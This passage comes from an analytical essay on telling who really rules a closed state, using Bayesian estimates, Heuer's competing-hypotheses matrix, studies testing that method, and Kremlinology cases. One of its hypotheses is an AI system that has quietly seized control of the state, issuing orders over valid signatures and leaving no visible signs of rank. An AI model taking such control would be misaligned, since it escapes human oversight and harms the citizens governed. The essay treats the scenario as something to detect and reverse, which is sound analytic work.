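| 30% chance that a ruling clique would stage the border failure | 7% | 68% | 19% | 7% |
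| 30% chance that an AI in control would enrich the relatives | 11% | 17% | 31% | 41% |

(Some rows add up to 101 because of rounding.) Each of the three kinds of capture is the most likely possibility in at least one row, and an informed person could defend any of the rows. The president's chance of being in charge is no higher than 50% in any row.

The analyst can narrow the staging rates by considering what each piece of evidence would cost a clique to stage. A press release about a rogue machine costs nothing, so she should expect many of them. Losing six days of customs revenue at a busy crossing is expensive, and the closure would anger merchants whom the clique needs. Thirty percent therefore seems too high a rate for staged closures, unless the clique has much to gain, such as relief from sanctions. She should also look for details that a forger would have had no reason to include,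 such as the closure stranding a shipment that belonged to one of the generals.

### Heuer's matrix

Intelligence services have a standard procedure for such problems, called Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH). Richards Heuer of the CIA developed it for especially difficult questions. He describes it in a chapter of the same name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999), a collection of articles he wrote for the agency's analysts between 1978 and 1986. Heuer complained that most analysts pick the answer they suspect, look for evidence that fits it, and stop when they find enough, without noticing that the same evidence fits other answers equally well.

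ACH has eight steps. The analyst lists every reasonable hypothesis, preferably with colleagues who think differently, and then lists the evidence, including her own assumptions and things she would expect to see but hasn't. She puts the hypotheses across the top of a matrix and the evidence down the side, and marks whether each item is consistent with each hypothesis. She deletes evidence that fits every hypothesis equally well. She then ranks the hypotheses by how much evidence contradicts them, checks how much the ranking depends on a few items, reports how likely each hypothesis is, and names future events that would change her mind.

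Heuer calls evidence diagnostic if it helps to separate the hypotheses. He gives the example of a fever, which is a good sign that a patient is ill but does little to identify the illness. Similarly, the president's long absence is a good sign that something is wrong but does little to show which hypothesis is correct.

Heuer also distinguishes hypotheses that lack evidence from those that evidence has disproved. He puts deception in the first group, since a well-planned deception should leave few traces. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after American intelligence had reported no sign that it would do so soon. Heuer thinks analysts should have asked whether they could expect to see preparations if India was hiding them. Likewise, an analyst who has found no evidence of a secret loyalty should consider whether she would have found any if one existed.

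Listing the hypotheses shows that the worked example has no column for drift. If the analyst gave drift a prior of 10 percent, taken from the president's share, and judged the three reports 15, 10 and 30 percent likely if drift were the explanation, its final probability would be about 11 percent. That is high enough to mention in her report, but adding drift would not change the order of the other explanations.

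ACH would probably rank mixed capture first and capture by AI second, whereas her calculation put capture by operators second. The vacancies and the border failure count against the president and the operators, the relatives' wealth counts against the AI, and nothing counts strongly against mixed capture. ACH has no step for priors. If she gave all four explanations equal priors in her calculation, capture by AI would come out at 42 percent instead of 16, and capture by operators at 6 percent instead of 24. Heuer tells analysts to list their assumptions among the evidence, so she could add a row for Svolik's count, though a single mark in the matrix would represent odds of ten to one poorly.

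### Whether the matrix helps

The first trials of ACH were small. One, with 24 participants, found that ACH reduced confirmation bias, the habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes, but only in people with no analysis experience. *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a better test with 50 trainee analysts at a British intelligence organisation. Half, chosen at random, received half a day of ACH training, and the others were given no technique.

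Each analyst had to work out which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 percent of the region's population. The analysts had 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and knew what percentage of each tribe each fact was true of. By Bayes's theorem, there was a 46 percent chance that he belonged to the tribe with 30 percent of the population and a 31 percent chance that he belonged to the largest tribe. In the ACH group, 36 percent of analysts chose the right tribe, compared with 33 percent in the control group and the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

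ACH changed how the analysts worked. Sixty percent of those who used it checked whether their conclusion would hold if their assumptions changed, compared with only one person in the control group. But only 12 percent of the ACH group used the tribes' shares of the population, compared with 52 percent of the others. The ACH group also applied their scoring rules less consistently, and nine of the 25 reached a conclusion that did not match their own matrix. Only five followed the instruction to count only contradictory evidence.

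Groups of 25 are too small to rule out a moderate effect on accuracy in either direction. The puzzle was also much tidier than real intelligence work, with exact figures and a truthful captive. Dhami and colleagues see no reason why ACH should do better when the evidence is messy. Heuer's defenders might answer that ACH is meant to expose hidden assumptions, so it would help little with a puzzle that has none.

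Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, partly answered that objection. They recruited 227 Canadian graduates online and asked them whether six graffiti suspects were gang members or street artists. For each suspect, participants saw a background check that used words such as "likely" and information from two informants with grades for reliability and credibility, as in real intelligence reports. The researchers could not score the answers for accuracy, so they tested whether they were coherent, for example whether the two probabilities for each suspect added up to one. People who used ACH did no better on any of the tests. They also tended to treat evidence that favoured neither hypothesis as support for one of them. However, presumably few of the participants were professional analysts, and they learned the method from a single slide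 and the exercise's instructions.

The most worrying result for our analyst, reported by Karvetski and Mandel, is that people who used ACH in another experiment tended to treat two perfectly correlated clues as independent, and did so even more when the overlap was made obvious. She would make the same mistake if she gave each of the defector's two stories its own row and added up the marks.

Her own calculation also deserves some suspicion. Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020), in *Improving Probability Judgment in Intelligence Analysis*, compared ACH with a method that takes people through Bayes's theorem in parts, and found that neither made their judgements more accurate. But Mandel (2015), in *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts*, gave 43 analysts brief instruction in how to lay out such problems, and their probabilities became more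 coherent and closer to those given by Bayes's theorem. The share who always chose the answer they had rated more probable rose from 53 to 83 percent. The training used diagrams that split a population into groups, much like the table of 100,000 countries.

On this evidence, a matrix is useful as a checklist, because it prompts analysts to test their assumptions and gives colleagues something definite to dispute. Analysts should not use its totals to choose the answer. Several analysts could fill in the probabilities separately and then compare them, to see at least whether they disagree about the priors, the defector or the chance of staging.

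### What Kremlinologists got right and wrong

Outsiders began judging who holds power in closed regimes long before they began testing their methods. In the best-known attempts, Western specialists on the Soviet Union studied the order of names, the placing of photographs and the wording of official titles. The CIA's *Neglected Source of Evidence* explains that Soviet leaders hid messages to one another in public texts. Journalists noticed if a leading figure missed the opera. But Western readers could miss the capital letter added to Nikita Khrushchev's Russian title of first secretary, even though they searched hundreds of copies of Pravda for signs of his status.

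Myron Rush, a political scientist at the RAND Corporation, became known for detecting Khrushchev's rise in details like this. In *Khrushchev and the Stalin Succession*, Rush (1957) studied how power had shifted since Stalin's death through what Soviet leaders and authoritative writers published, and argued that a good deal of it had passed beyond the small circle at the top.

Rush was right about Khrushchev, but it is hard to tell how much the capital letter contributed. Georgy Malenkov, Stalin's first successor as premier, lost a struggle with Khrushchev in January 1955, and the CIA's *From the July Plenum (1955) to the 20th Party Congress* concludes that this made Khrushchev "unquestionably 'number one'", though without the full support of his colleagues. A reader who ignored Pravda's typography and tracked who lost office might have reached the same view.

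Rush (1962), in *Khrushchev's Limited Dictatorship*, observed that Khrushchev had to justify his policies to the party's Central Committee, lacked the prestige of Lenin or Stalin, and could not deter opponents by threatening terrible punishment. Rush was describing what Svolik calls a contested autocrat. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964.

But he had not given a date, and the event surprised almost everyone. On 14 October 1964 the leadership accepted Khrushchev's "resignation", supposedly on grounds of age and health. The next day an American intelligence note, published in the Office of the Historian's *Khrushchev's Downfall and Its Consequences, October 1964*, called the move sudden and forced. The move was certainly forced, but the plotters had spent a long time recruiting regional party officials without outsiders noticing.

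The reasons for Khrushchev's fall were no clearer. In *Memorandum for the Record*, McCone, the director of the CIA, recorded what he had said within two days of the news. He offered three possible causes and thought that Moscow would probably try to settle its quarrel with China, though he called this conjecture. By 1969 Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border. At the end of December 1964 the agency was still reviewing the evidence on why Khrushchev had gone, according to *The Soviet Political Scene* (CIA, 1964).

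The contrast between 1955 and 1964 probably depends less on the readers' skill than on what the leaders wanted known. A man who has won needs officials to know whom to obey, so he leaves signs of his rank where they will look, while plotters need to keep their plans hidden. If three men rule our president's country, their rank should sooner or later show in the gazette or in the seating at a parade. An AI system that issues orders over valid signatures doesn't need such signs, so their absence after a year would be weak evidence that an AI system is in control. It would be weak because a clique might also be content to rule unseen.

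A claim about North Korea is much closer to the present question. In 2014 Jang Jin-sung, a former propaganda official who had defected ten years earlier, said that Kim Jong Un was a figurehead and that the ruling party's Organisation and Guidance Department held the real power. Kim then disappeared from public view for almost six weeks, which seemed to support Jang's claim, but he returned walking with a stick, which suggested a medical reason for his absence.

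Jang knew the system from inside, but he left seven years before Kim took power, so he could not have seen who gave the orders in 2014. Later events mostly count against his claim. Kim still leads the country, and in 2020 a party meeting under him dismissed Ri Man Gon, whom outside analysts had identified as the department's head. Someone who believes Jang could reply that the department let its own chief be dismissed so that Kim would appear to be in charge, but Dahl objected to this sort of defence. A weaker version of Jang's claim, that the department has great influence over appointments, may well be true.

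Famous cases like these cannot give a success rate, because people remember the brilliant successes and the embarrassing failures. As with Iran's invisible leader, every candidate for power in these cases was a person or a committee, so an analyst looking for an AI system behind a ruler has even less of a record to rely on.

### Reporting and acting on an unresolved judgement

If the analyst tells the ambassador that the president has "probably" lost power, the ambassador may take this to mean anything from slightly more likely than not to almost certain. Heuer put the possible range at 55 to 85 percent. In *Improving Intelligence Analysis with Decision Science*, Dhami, Mandel and colleagues consider intelligence agencies' reliance on such words ineffective and recommend exploring the use of numbers wherever feasible. But "44 percent" sounds like a measurement, even though several guesses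 went into it.

A range deals with both problems if the analyst explains what would change it. She could write that there is a 67 to 93 percent chance that the president no longer decides, and that the embassy doesn't know who does. She would add that capture by operators and mixed capture are the leading explanations, and that the choice between them depends mostly on one defector's account of a border closure. Capture by AI is less likely on most assumptions, but its probability ranges from 3 to 41 percent, and she should report both ends. She should also separate the question of whether the president still decides from the question of who has replaced him, because she has much better evidence on the first.

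She should also write down now what would change her mind, so that it is harder to explain the events away in March. If someone who has never met the defector describes the operators' failed attempts to open the border, she will raise her estimates for mixed capture and capture by AI. If a general reverses a decision that the system has tried to protect, she will lower her estimate for capture by AI sharply. If the regime fills the audit office with competent people, she will lower it somewhat.

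Some decisions don't require an answer. Suppose a foreign government is considering whether to help remove the operators. Score the result as a gain of 1 if operators have captured the state, a loss of 2 under mixed capture, a loss of 3 if the president still decides, and a loss of 5 under capture by AI, when the country can least afford to lose them. With all three reports at face value, the expected score is

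$$0.24 \times 1 - 0.44 \times 2 - 0.16 \times 3 - 0.16 \times 5 \approx -1.9$$

It is about −1.0 without the border report and −0.2 if a clique might have staged the failure. The scores and probabilities are both invented, but on these assumptions the government should leave the operators alone even when it thinks they are probably the culprits.

The better choices for now require few resources, are easy to reverse, and are useful under more than one explanation. The ambassador can keep talking to both the president and the directorate, and pay for results she can see on the ground instead of promises. She can advise her government not to sell the directorate chips or a new model until it knows who would be using them. Her staff can look for a second witness to the border closure. She can also quietly help the dismissed auditors and the three engineers who know how to restore last year's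 version of the system to stay safe and within reach, because anyone who wants to regain control of the system will need them.
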